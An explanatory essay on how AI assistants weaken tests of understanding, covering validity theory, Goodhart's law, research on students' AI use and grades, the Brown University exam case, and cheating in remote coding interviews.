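# AI assistants helping staff pass tests of their own understanding

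## What is a test of understanding, and how can an AI assistant make it fail?

Universities, employers and regulators often need to know whether a person understands a subject, a job, a machine or a set of safety rules. They can't observe understanding directly, so they infer it from the person's answers in an exam, a quiz or an interview. A comprehension check is any such test meant to show that people understand what they are responsible for. AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language, can now handle many of the same questions. A candidate who uses one during the test can give good answers without being able to produce them alone.

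Suppose a software engineer has to approve code, written by an AI, that changes how an online shop retries a card payment after a failure. Before the code goes live, the company requires the engineer to pass a five-question quiz on the change. One question asks what happens if the server restarts after charging the card but before recording the charge. The answer is that the shop charges the customer twice. The engineer has the same AI open in another window, pastes the question in, and copies across its clear and correct reply. The engineer does the same with the other four questions and scores five out of five. The company now has a record that someone who understands the code approved it. The engineer may understand it, but anyone who used the AI this way would have got the same score.

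### Understanding as something a person can do

We need a testable account of understanding to say what the quiz missed. The philosopher Catherine Elgin describes understanding, roughly, as commitment to a connected body of information that rests on fact, responds to evidence, and lets its holder draw nontrivial inferences. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) turn that description into five abilities: to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. They wrote for people deciding whether to deploy an advanced AI system, but the list also applies to the engineer. Someone who understands the payment code can trace why a badly timed restart makes the shop charge twice and explain that to a colleague in their own words. They can predict what happens if the bank starts responding slowly, find any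 other faults, and say what would have to change if the shop began taking payment in instalments.

Recall is missing from the list. An engineer could recite the name of every function and have none of the five abilities.

Nobody understands all of a large system, so a check also needs some idea of how much understanding is enough. Barrett and colleagues would have the decision-maker answer, for each part of the case, whether they understand it and whether their decision depends on understanding it. A gap in understanding is tolerable if the decision does not depend on filling it. If the decision does, the person must close the gap, give reasons for trusting someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar line for programmers. They argue that programmers do not need to memorise syntax, but need to know enough to reason about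 how the code can fail, what its designers intended, and its invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as one charge per order.

Both papers are proposals. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all five abilities, partly by working through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI to write its product code, but they have not yet tried the tests on anyone. The list is a sensible account of what to look for, but no one yet knows how well these abilities can be measured.

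### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Testing specialists use the word validity for how well a result supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. The usual definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly. In the *Standards*, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a given use. Shepard (2016) calls this the consensus definition and defends the way it joins interpretation and use in a single idea. (A revision of the *Standards* is under way. According to NCME's *President’s Message* (2026), from one of the three bodies, it was on track in June for public comment in early autumn.)

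On this definition, a test can be valid only for a particular purpose. A mathematics exam that is a good guide to which course a pupil should take next may be a bad way to judge whether the teacher deserves promotion. Likewise, the payment quiz might be decent evidence that the engineer has read the change but poor evidence that they would notice something wrong with it.

Some theorists object that the consensus definition combines two different questions: what a score means and whether anyone is justified in acting on it. The objection is reasonable, because a company could be right that an engineer understands the code and still be foolish to make that the only condition for releasing it. But the dispute matters less here, because AI assistance undermines the meaning of the score, and therefore every use that relies on that meaning.

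To get from "five out of five" to "this engineer understands the change", the company has to assume several things:

- The questions cover the parts of the change that matter.
- Nobody can reliably answer them without understanding those parts.
- The answers came from the engineer.
- People who do well on such quizzes catch more bad code than people who do badly.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, answers written by an AI assistant don't show whether staff understand the material, however good the team's questions are.

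Test designers distinguish two ways a score can mislead. It may vary with something irrelevant, as when a reading test partly measures how familiar a child already is with the topic, or the test may leave out much of what it is supposed to measure. Answers pasted from an AI assistant cause the first problem, since scores then depend on who has a capable assistant and is willing to use it. The obvious fix can worsen the second. If the company replaces its written questions with a locked-down multiple-choice quiz, it may well keep the assistant out, but staff will no longer have to explain or revise anything.

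Times Higher Education's *AI* (2025) quotes Phillip Dawson, who co-directs a centre for research on assessment at Deakin University in Australia, as saying that "validity matters more than cheating" and that cheating and AI have taken over the debate about assessment. The argument for his view is that an institution needs to know whether a person can do what the certificate claims, and cheating matters chiefly because it leaves the institution certifying something for which it has no evidence. Definitions of cheating are mostly lists of forbidden acts, which disagree with one another and go out of date with each new tool. A ban on AI that nobody can enforce looks worse than no ban, because examiners go on reading the answers as if everyone had obeyed. Giving no credit for a pasted answer is ordinary assessment and needs no moral verdict, because the candidate has not yet shown the ability.

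An employer may reply that it cares a good deal whether the person approving its code lied about how they passed the quiz. That seems right, but a conclusion about honesty needs its own evidence, because an honest engineer may not understand the code at all.

### Three conclusions that one score can hide

"She understands the code" may mean that she can work out its behaviour without AI help during the test, that she can do so with AI help, or that she can tell when the AI is wrong. People switch between these meanings, and each needs a different test.

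Unaided ability matters when the assistant is unavailable, or when a person is there specifically to give a judgement that does not come from the machine. The natural way to test it is to remove the assistant. One check that Barrett and colleagues propose requires the decision-maker to defend the safety case without automated help.

Ability with AI is closer to how many people now work, and an employer might reasonably care about little else, much as few employers care whether an accountant can do long division. But if the assistant alone would get full marks, a perfect score from the engineer and the assistant together does not show what the engineer contributed. Lin and colleagues describe a "Capability–Comprehension Gap", in which a person's performance with AI improves while their own grasp of the task decays. Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's research, so it cannot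 settle how common the gap is, but the mechanism is plausible. During routine work, the assistant fills in for whatever the person does not know, and the gap goes unnoticed until something unusual happens and somebody has to work out which assumption failed. Lin and colleagues add that reading a rationale is different from being able to regenerate it under pressure, and a quiz taken with the AI open cannot detect that difference.

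Testing whether someone can tell when the AI is wrong requires another kind of test, in which the AI makes a mistake. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving the person automated output that is plausible but logically flawed. For the payment code, an examiner might hand over an AI-written note claiming that the bank ignores any repeated request, when in fact it ignores only repeats that carry the same reference number, and see whether the engineer objects. Someone who does well on this test doesn't necessarily do well on the others. A strong programmer may, when tired, accept a fluent mistake that a mediocre one would notice.

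Most of the job of approving AI-written code is catching the AI's errors. A quiz taken with the assistant open is weak evidence that someone can do this, because they can answer correctly by copying whenever the assistant is right.

### When the help arrives, and who allows it

Assistance can come at different times, and the timing changes what a score means.

Help before a test may be simple teaching. If the AI walks the engineer through the payment code on Monday and she answers unaided on Tuesday, her score reflects understanding that the AI helped to create, which is a good result for the company. The AI could instead guess the likely questions and give her model answers to memorise. Both kinds of preparation can lead to the same answers on the test. Changing a question, for example by asking what happens if the restart comes *before* the charge, may show whether she understands the code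 or has memorised the answers.

During the test, an assistant can supply the answer or give much less help, such as translating a question for a candidate whose first language is not English. Afterwards, it may mark the answers or summarise an interview for a manager who was not there. A marker that rewards polish over substance will distort the result even if every candidate worked alone.

Whether the rules permit the help is a separate question from whether the score is valid. If a company allows AI in its quiz, staff who use it aren't cheating, but the company has no evidence of what they understand unaided. An engineer who breaks a ban on AI only to have a question translated has cheated, but her score may still accurately reflect what she knows. Rules do affect validity in one respect, because whoever reads the score has to know the conditions under which the candidate earned it, and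 a rule that people quietly ignore misleads the reader about those conditions.

### Why the pressure falls on the test

People usually take comprehension checks because they need to pass, whether to earn a degree, get a job or get back to work. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more decision-makers rely on a number, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

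Exams were among the early examples. Strathern wrote that the more everyone expects an upper-second degree, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Campbell described an experiment in Texarkana in which contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to the children's gains on an achievement test. They taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers were aiming at general competence, but that they lost this value once the scores became the goal.

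*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways a measure can stop tracking its goal. The one that fits the quiz best is a version of what economists call the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. When a measure is rewarded, the people chasing the reward find another cause of high scores, one that was constant or unobserved when the measure was set up, and exploit it. For most of the history of testing, candidates in an unsupervised quiz had no quick and easy source of good answers to questions about a particular piece of code. Quiz writers could ignore that factor because it hardly varied, but it varies now that candidates can get answers from an AI assistant.

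### A worked illustration

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a company tests 100 staff, of whom 70 understand the system and 30 do not. Those who understand it pass with probability 0.95, allowing for slips, and the others pass with probability 0.10, through luck or partial knowledge. On average, 66.5 of the first group and 3 of the second pass. The test is useful because about 96% of those who pass understand the system, compared with 70% of all staff.

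Now let some of the 30 use an assistant that raises their chance of passing to 0.95, without teaching them anything.

| Share of the 30 who use an assistant | Staff who pass | Of these, do not understand | Share of passers who understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 3 | 96% |
| 60% | 84.8 | 18.3 | 78% |
| All | 95 | 28.5 | 70% |

When 60% of the staff who don't understand the material use an AI assistant, six times as many people pass without understanding. When all of them use it, they are as likely to pass as the staff who do understand. The share of passers who understand then falls to 70%, the same as among all staff, so the company learns nothing from a pass about whether someone understands.

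The damage is greater when fewer staff understand the system. If only 30 of the 100 understand it, about 80% of those who pass understand it when nobody uses an assistant. That figure drops to 40% when 60% of the other 70 use one. So the damage is greatest when a company most needs a working check, for instance just after it has adopted a system that few of its staff know.

The problem doesn't show in the pass rate, which goes up. In the first example it rises from about 70% to 85%, which a training department would report as a success. The same rise could come from good teaching. If teaching had raised the number who understand the system from 70 to 88, and nobody had used an assistant, the pass rate would also be about 85%, and nearly 99% of those who passed would understand the system.

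## How much do students use AI on university assessments, and what does it do to their scores?

How badly AI assistance damages a comprehension check depends on how many people use it and what they use it for. Most of the evidence on both comes from universities, which set a lot of unsupervised work and already had years of grades on file when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### What students report

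In December 2025 the polling company Savanta surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95% had used AI for some purpose that academic year, and that 94% had at some time used it to prepare assessed work, up from 53% in the 2024 survey and 89% in the 2025 survey.

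The 94% includes very different uses of AI. Of all respondents, 61% had asked an AI to explain a concept, 49% had used one to summarise an article and 36% to search the internet. A quarter had put AI-written text into their work after editing it. Only 12% had put it in unedited, but that was up from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The margin of error on the 12% is about two points either way, so the rise is probably real.

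The 94% includes students who asked AI for explanations, which can be ordinary studying, so it isn't a cheating rate. Students who edited AI text are hard to classify, since editing can mean rebuilding the argument or changing a few words.

The 12% isn't a cheating rate either. Savanta asked whether students had *ever* included AI text directly, so a student who did it for one paragraph counts the same as one who did it for three years of essays. Some courses also now encourage or require students to use AI. In the same survey, 15% thought including AI text directly was acceptable, more than the 12% who had done it.

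On the other hand, people tend to keep quiet about what could get them into trouble, and many students already worry that software will flag their honest work as AI-written. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys designed to make cheating easier to admit, in which 20% to 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat. It also describes an earlier study, led by Rismanchian, of the behaviour and written work of 70 undergraduates. Between 41% and 70% of them had a chatbot do most of the work at least once, and more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. The sample is too small to give a general rate, but if denial is anywhere near that common, 12% is more likely to be too low than too high.

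### Course grades before and after ChatGPT

If students hand in AI work that earns better marks than their own would have, grades should rise most in courses where AI can do most of the graded work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) looked for that pattern at a large, selective public university in Texas, using data on 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025.

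Chirikov gave each course an exposure score, the share of its required tasks that involved writing or coding. He took the tasks from syllabuses that the university had published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. He then compared how grades changed in courses with higher and lower scores, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. In words, his equation is:

share of A grades = course effect + year effect + β × (after ChatGPT × exposure) + error

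The course effect absorbs anything permanently different about a course, such as a generous marker, and the year effect absorbs anything that changed across the whole university, such as grade inflation. β is then the extra change after ChatGPT in a course that consists entirely of writing and coding, compared with a course that has none.

Chirikov's estimate of β is 13 percentage points, which compares a course where every task involved writing or coding with a course where none did. Few courses are at either extreme. On average, 24% of a course's tasks involved writing or coding, so the estimate implies about 3 extra points for an average course compared with one that had no such tasks. The average share of A grades across all 319 courses rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025. For the same comparison between extremes, average grades rose by 0.12 on a 4-point scale, while the share of D and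 F grades did not detectably change.

More A grades could also mean that students learned more with AI's help, or that stronger students had moved into these courses. To test this, Chirikov divided the courses by how much take-home work counted toward the grade, with the dividing line at 30%. Better learning or better students should raise grades however a course assesses them, while having AI do take-home work can raise them only where that work counts. Exposure to AI had almost no effect on the share of A grades in courses where take-home work counted for less, and the effect was 16 points larger in the rest. This is the study's best evidence that AI was doing students' work for them, although the margin of error is wide (roughly 4 to 29 points).

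He also repeated the analysis with oral presentations, where AI gives less help, and found no significant effect on grades. This check is weaker because the estimate was 6 points with a standard error of 9, so the effect could still be as large as the one for writing and coding.

The effect looks smaller at another American university. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues analysed the grades of 122,663 students in 1,391 courses at a public university in the Midwest. They used syllabuses from 2019 to score each course by how much of the final grade came from work students did out of the instructor's sight.

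Zumel Dumlao and colleagues chose 2019 because of the pandemic, which is the main difficulty for all research of this kind. In 2020 and 2021 courses went online, take-home work expanded and marking probably softened. Courses were still returning to normal, at different speeds, when ChatGPT arrived. The researchers therefore made two estimates of how much ChatGPT raised average grades in a course with only unsupervised work, compared with a course that had none. If the pandemic's effects had gone by 2023, the increase was 0.01 grade points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If those effects persisted, it was 0.07, which is statistically significant but small. Under either assumption, they can rule out an increase above 0.11, which is less than half the step from a B- to a B.

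These results conflict with Chirikov's less than they seem to. For A grades alone, the Midwestern estimates are 11 points if the pandemic's effects had faded and 3 points if they persisted, and the share of A grades was already rising there before ChatGPT. Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026) found that AI raised grades at an Israeli university by about 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied on take-home work. After comparing their own figures with these, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues conclude that the three studies differ less in the size of the effect than in how they interpret it.

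Many students may have used AI even though grades rose only slightly. Nearly half the grades in Texas were already As, which left limited room to rise. Instructors who grade on a curve would give the same spread of grades if the whole class used AI, and others may have set harder assignments. So the spread of grades can stay the same while each grade becomes less informative about the student.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues used scores from the SAT and ACT, the US college admissions tests, to check whether AI had changed which students get good grades. Before the pandemic, a student with 100 more SAT points than a classmate earned, on average, 0.21 more grade points in the same course. If AI had changed who does well, this link should have weakened most in courses with a lot of unsupervised work. The researchers found no such weakening and can rule out one larger than about a sixth. This is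 some evidence that grades still rank students roughly as they used to. But admissions scores measure what students could do before college, and a student with an excellent score can still hand in an AI-written essay on a subject they never learned.

### What else could lower a supervised score

Researchers get closer to the question by comparing results with and without supervision. If scores are high at home and low in the exam hall, AI-written answers are one explanation, but there are others:

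- **Exam stress.** Students in an exam hall have less time, more anxiety and no chance to sleep on a problem.
- **Different content.** The exam may be harder than the homework, or may test something else.
- **Lost learning.** Students who let AI do their practice may know less by the time of the exam.
- **Selection.** The people who sit the supervised test may differ from those who did the unsupervised work.

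Stress can make the supervised score too low to reflect what the student understands. If the score is low because of lost learning, it is valid, because the student doesn't know the material.

People also scored lower under supervision before AI assistants were common, so a lower supervised score is not enough to show that anyone used AI. Topaz and Bahl (2026) collect evidence from that period in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*. Dendir and Maxwell (2020) studied 648 students in two online courses and found that average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower after the university introduced webcam proctoring. In a meta-analysis of 49 studies with more than 100,000 test takers, Steger and colleagues (2020) found that people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on ability tests without supervision.

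### The same questions at home and in a test centre

The best way to rule out differences in content is to use the same questions. The placement test from ALEKS, the publisher McGraw Hill's online mathematics platform, makes this possible because some students sit it in a supervised centre and others at home. More than 400 American colleges use the test to decide which mathematics course a new student may take.

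Rismanchian and colleagues divided the test's questions into word problems and graph problems. Word problems consist entirely of text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and get an answer in seconds. Graph problems require the student to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen, so a chatbot is much less help. If students had become faster for reasons unrelated to AI, such as better schooling or a smoother website, they should have sped up on both kinds of problem, and in both places.

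Across 12.2 million responses, the time students at home spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. There was no detectable change in supervised centres.

Students can answer faster without copying, so the researchers also looked at whether answers were correct. ALEKS normally picks questions to suit each student, which would distort the comparison, so they used only the roughly one in 30 questions that it assigns at random. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% at home and fell by 25% under supervision. (Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.) For a question that 60% of students used to answer correctly, changes of that size would mean about 74% at home and 53% in the test centre.

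A new curriculum or a weaker intake would probably move results at home and under supervision in the same direction. AI assistance during the test explains the rise at home. The fall under supervision looks more like lost learning, which fits data from the platform's ordinary lessons. College students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems, and high school students' fell by 31.3%. There was no detectable change among Grade 5 pupils, who are about ten years old and have less freedom to use a chatbot.

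An experiment cited by Rismanchian and colleagues supports the same mechanism. Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of about 1,000 high-school students access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better than the others during practice, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without GPT-4. If something similar is happening among college entrants, the unsupervised test has become less trustworthy just as entrants have more gaps in their knowledge.

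This design accounts well for stress, because supervised exams were stressful before ChatGPT too, and it removes differences in content. It accounts less well for selection, because nobody randomly assigned students to take the test at a test centre or at home. For example, if weaker readers became more likely to take the supervised test after 2022, supervised scores would fall more on word problems than on graph problems.

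The accuracy results also rest on far less data than the response times, with 6,698 answers under supervision and 3,223 at home. The true fall in accuracy under supervision could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Nobody observed students using AI, and the lesson and placement data come from different groups, so the researchers cannot check whether the students who skipped practice were the ones who later answered wrongly. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill. Even so, I know of no innocent explanation that easily fits accuracy rising at home while falling in the test centre.

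### Does homework still predict the exam?

If homework reflects a student's own ability, the students with the best homework should tend to do best in the exam, even if the exam is harder and the average score is lower. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Wang, Xia and Ye (2026), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, made the comparison in eleven classes across three courses. Students did the homework unsupervised and took the midterm and final in person without AI. The table gives the range of class averages and correlations in each course.

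| Course, 2025 | Homework | Midterm | Final | Homework–final correlation | Midterm–final correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Calculus, spring (2 classes) | 97–99 | 90–91 | 73–76 | 0.41 to 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Linear Algebra, spring (4 classes) | 94–100 | 75–82 | 58–79 | −0.18 to 0.52 | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| Linear Algebra, autumn (3 classes) | 91–100 | 82–87 | 49–51 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.58 |
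| Calculus III, autumn (2 classes) | 97–99 | 82–83 | 53–57 | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.54 to 0.69 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that AI has replaced much of the students' own thinking, especially in the more conceptual courses. Their correlations show only that homework predicted final exam scores less well than the supervised midterm did. Across the eleven classes, the average correlation with the final was about 0.35 for homework and about 0.56 for the midterm, and the midterm was the better predictor in nine classes. We would expect this if AI had done some of the homework, but also if the homework were simply easy. In one class the homework average was 99.7 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and scores that vary so little can't predict much, whoever did the work. The study has no classes from before ChatGPT for comparison.

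The large drops in average scores are even weaker evidence. In the autumn Linear Algebra classes, scores fell by 10 to 13 points between the homework and the midterm, and by another 33 to 38 points between the midterm and the final. Both exams were supervised, so AI-written homework cannot directly explain the larger drop. Different content probably explains much of it, since the instructor's autumn final emphasised concepts, whereas the spring final had emphasised calculation. Students may also have learned less, but the study's design cannot separate the two effects.

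Wang and colleagues also emphasize the class with a correlation of −0.18, which they interpret as a sign that the students who relied most on AI learned least. But Linear Algebra classes had only 25 to 30 students, and in a group that small, chance can easily produce a correlation of −0.18 when there is no relationship. A more useful result is that handwritten homework did no better than online homework. Students can copy an AI's working by hand, so handwritten steps are weak evidence that the student worked them out.

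### The Brown University exam

The best-known case of scores collapsing under supervision comes from an economics course. Topaz and Bahl reconstruct the case from press reports and the professor's essay. After a shooting on campus in December 2025, Roberto Serrano of Brown University set a take-home midterm for the first time in his advanced course on welfare economics. Students had eleven hours for a two-hour test and were on their honour not to consult anything. Enrolment, usually about 30, reached 86 after he announced the format.

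The class averaged 96 out of 100 on the midterm, with about 40 perfect papers. Serrano's earlier midterms, which he describes as easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. Many papers proved one result by the same roundabout argument, and ChatGPT produced that argument when he gave it the question. He then announced a supervised final and said he would void the midterm if the two sets of grades did not roughly match. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. The other 59 averaged just under 49, and no previous final in the course had averaged below 65. Serrano said publicly that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

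The widely reported fall from 96 to about 49 compares 86 students with the 59 who stayed. Inside Higher Ed, a news site, published both scores for each of those 59 without naming them, which let Topaz and Bahl compare the same people. The 59 students' average fell from 95.7 to 48.8, so the departures did not cause the fall, although they may have affected its size.

Critics of Serrano offered innocent explanations for the drop in scores: a harder exam, less time, anxiety after the shooting, and the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Topaz and Bahl accept that the averages alone cannot separate these from AI use, so they mainly look at which students' scores fell and by how much. As proposed, stress and difficulty lower everyone's scores by a similar amount, so the stronger students on the midterm should still be among the stronger ones on the final.

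To see how strong the link should be, they use a standard model of test scores:

score = command of the material + luck on the day

Topaz and Bahl's model assumes that command of the material varies across the class with a standard deviation of 12 points, and luck with a standard deviation of 7. A student's command of the material is the same on both exams but their luck is not, so the correlation between the two scores should be 12² / (12² + 7²), or about 0.75. After they limited scores to between 0 and 100 and removed 27 students from each simulated class, the correlation averaged 0.59. In the real class it was 0.06, lower than in any of 2,000 simulated classes. Changes in individual students' scores between the exams ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100, and were about twice as spread out as the model predicts.

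The 12 and the 7 are assumptions, but real students' scores provide a baseline. In a few of the studies that Steger and colleagues pooled, the same people took tests with and without supervision, and their two scores correlated at 0.58. Chan and Ahn (2023) found a correlation of 0.59 among roughly 2,000 students in 18 courses that had moved online during the pandemic. In a review of surveys by Newton and Essex (2024), 54.7% of students admitted cheating in online exams during the pandemic. So 0.58 is roughly the correlation when cheating was common but AI assistants were not, and the Brown figure is far below it.

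Topaz and Bahl also ran a test that needs no model, in which they shuffled the final scores among the students 100,000 times. The real pairing looked like a random one. With only 59 students, this test would usually miss a weak link, but more than 90% of the time it would detect a link as strong as the innocent explanations predict.

They then tested those explanations under looser assumptions. When they let each student's knowledge of the material change by a different amount between the exams, as if some had studied hard and others had given up, at most 2 in 300 simulated classes resembled the real one. Luck could reproduce the pattern only if exam scores were mostly random. To model selection, they removed either the most able students or those with the best midterm scores, but they could not model students who left because they expected to fail.

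The only innocent explanation that still fits the scores is that the final tested different material from the midterm. In simulations where the two exams tested unrelated things and nobody cheated, 41% of classes had a correlation at least as low as the real one and score changes at least as widely spread. This explanation seems unlikely, because Serrano wrote both exams for the same course and Topaz and Bahl know of no public account of the final covering different material, but that judgement is based on the circumstances rather than the scores. Deciding whether students used AI or copied from each other also depends on circumstantial evidence, such as some study partners having handed in papers with identical errors.

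### From a class to a student

The Brown scores show that, for the students who stayed, midterm marks did not detectably predict their results in the exam room. Whatever the cause, an examiner who wanted to know what these students could do unaided had good reason to disregard the midterm. Serrano's decision to void it for everyone fits that evidence, though whether a professor should change the grading scheme mid-course is a separate question.

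The scores don't support his count of at least 50 students. Topaz and Bahl fitted a model that treats the class as a blend of linked and unlinked pairs of scores, and it put 96.5% of the weight on unlinked pairs. That weight can't be read as the share of students who cheated, because when they fitted the same model to simulated classes in which nobody cheated, the average weight ran from 16% to 85%, depending on how the simulation worked. About 22 of the 27 students who left reportedly had perfect midterms, which looks suspicious, but none of the 27 has a final score to compare, so we can't tell how they would have done.

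The scores prove even less about any one student, because a correlation describes a group. A student whose score fell from 100 to 40 may have pasted every answer from ChatGPT, or may have worked honestly at home and panicked in the exam hall. A student who scored well both times may have used AI on the midterm and then learned the material for the final. Topaz and Bahl decline to publish a probability of cheating for each student, because a ranked list would look like evidence against individuals when it isn't.

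Brown's academic code committee insisted on evidence about each student, and Topaz and Bahl defend that standard. The roundabout proof comes closer to meeting it, because it appears in particular students' papers and an examiner can ask those students to explain it.

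## How have coding interviews and employers' tests of staff held up?

An employer has only a few hours to assess a programmer before hiring, whereas a university can compare a student's essays with years of exam results. Software companies mostly use those hours for two kinds of comprehension check. In a remote coding interview, the candidate writes code in a shared online editor during a video call while an engineer from the company watches and asks questions. The problem is usually a puzzle about algorithms, such as finding the shortest route through a maze, and many interviewers take it from LeetCode, a website of practice problems. In a take-home test, the candidate works alone on a longer task, within a time limit or by a deadline.

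In a coding interview held by video call, the candidate may be reading an AI assistant's answer out of the interviewer's view, because the interviewer sees only the candidate's face and whatever part of the screen the candidate shares. Interviews had seemed safer than take-home tests, where a candidate could always get help from a friend, because the interviewer could watch the candidate work out the answer.

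In ChatGPT's early days, interviewing.io, a company that arranges practice interviews, ran an experiment in which candidates used the chatbot to cheat. Lerner's *How is AI changing interview processes?* summarised the results a year and a half later. Candidates cheated easily when the interviewer used a LeetCode question word for word, and small changes to the question made no significant difference to how well they did. Only questions that interviewers had written from scratch were largely resistant to cheating.

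The likely reason is that the model's training data included the published questions and many solutions to them. A new question required it to reason, which early models did badly. Later models could solve some new questions too. Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, describes a live interview question that he wrote in 2023 for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He based it on an obscure problem from his own work so that it would test problem-solving more than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions don't resist AI either.

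### What interviewers report

In 2025 interviewing.io surveyed 67 people who interview programmers, most of them at the largest technology companies, such as Google, Meta and Amazon. Lerner reports that 81% of the interviewers at those companies had suspected candidates of using AI to cheat, and about a third had caught someone doing it. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #146*, put the share who had caught someone at 31%, based on the first 63 responses.

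These are shares of interviewers, not candidates. If each interviewer had done 50 interviews since AI assistants became common, catching a cheat in only 0.8% of interviews would mean that about a third of interviewers had caught at least one. A suspicion in 3.3% of interviews would be enough for 81% of interviewers to have had one. The survey doesn't measure the true rate of cheating, which could be much higher than either figure because a candidate who cheats well arouses no suspicion. It does show that interviewers at these companies commonly doubt that candidates' answers are their own.

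In the survey, 58% of interviewers at the largest companies had responded by changing their questions, though only 21% said they had deliberately made them harder. None said their company had given up algorithmic puzzles. Some now write long descriptions with complicated set-ups, or combine several techniques in one problem. Others only vary a well-known question, which had already failed in interviewing.io's own experiment. The survey didn't measure whether any of the new questions work.

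About a third had changed how they ask questions, and now ask why the candidate chose an approach or what would happen if someone deleted a particular line. One Netflix interviewer returns to an earlier question five minutes later, in different words, to see whether the answer is consistent. These interviews are closer to an oral exam than to a puzzle with a right answer, and they give evidence about more of the abilities that make up understanding. They also require interviewers who listen closely, and Lerner doubts that companies will invest in training them.

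Few companies had changed anything centrally. Only 11% of interviewers at the largest companies said their employer used software to detect cheating, and nearly all of them worked at Meta. Meta also had interviewers record whether they suspected each candidate of cheating, and required candidates in most interviews to share their whole screen and turn off background blur. At a somewhat smaller company, one interviewer complained that the company was moving slowly "despite numerous incidents of cheating".

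Start-ups changed their interviews faster. Two-thirds of the start-up respondents said that AI had meaningfully changed their company's interviews, although only 11 of the first 63 responses came from start-ups. Many of those companies had dropped take-home tests. Orosz explains that candidates were giving the task to a tool such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so companies learned almost nothing about them from the results. Some replaced the take-home test with an interview in which the candidate uses AI openly.

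### Cheating rates from companies that sell detection

Firms that sell interview software publish much more dramatic figures. The interview platform Fabric analysed nearly 20,000 interviews from July 2025 to January 2026, according to *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time*, an article by SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff. Fabric found signs of cheating in 38.5% of candidates, and in 48% of those applying for technical jobs.

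A sign of cheating here is a flag raised by Fabric's software. To turn flags into a rate of cheating, we need to know how often the software flags cheats and how often it flags honest people:

share flagged = share who cheat × chance of flagging a cheat + share who are honest × chance of flagging an honest candidate

The article gives neither chance. The table shows what 38.5% would mean under three invented but reasonable pairs.

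| Chance of flagging a cheat | Chance of flagging an honest candidate | Share of candidates who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 17% |
| 80% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 5% | 74% |

So the same 38.5% could come from a pool in which a sixth of candidates cheated or one in which three-quarters did. Fabric's customers may also attract unusual applicants, and Fabric benefits when cheating looks common because it sells protection against it.

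The SHRM article mainly features another vendor, Testlify, whose co-founder Namrata Kamdar lists the signs her company looks for. One is finishing a 25- to 30-minute test in under ten minutes, and another is doing better on multiple-choice questions than on questions that describe a situation at work. Both are consistent with AI assistance, but an experienced programmer may also be quick, and almost everyone finds questions about applying knowledge harder. The third sign, a high score followed by poor answers to questions about the same work, is better evidence because it checks whether the candidate can explain what they submitted. Kamdar warns that more monitoring means more false positives.

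The same article cites a 2026 report by Fabric in which 59% of hiring managers suspected candidates of using AI tools during live assessments. This doesn't show that suspicion fell from interviewing.io's 81% the year before, because Fabric's figure covers hiring managers in general, while interviewing.io's covers people who personally interview programmers at the biggest technology companies.

### Back to meeting in person

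An interviewer in the same room as the candidate can see what the candidate is using. In the 2025 survey, half of the interviewers at the largest companies expected a return to in-person interviews soon, compared with 29% at slightly smaller ones. All the Apple respondents expected it, as did 78% of those from Microsoft, 67% from Google and 55% from Meta. As Orosz points out, these are engineers' guesses, and engineers don't decide who pays for candidates' flights and hotels. Colleagues often disagreed. One Meta interviewer said the company had already tried in-person interviews again and that they had been "a total failure".

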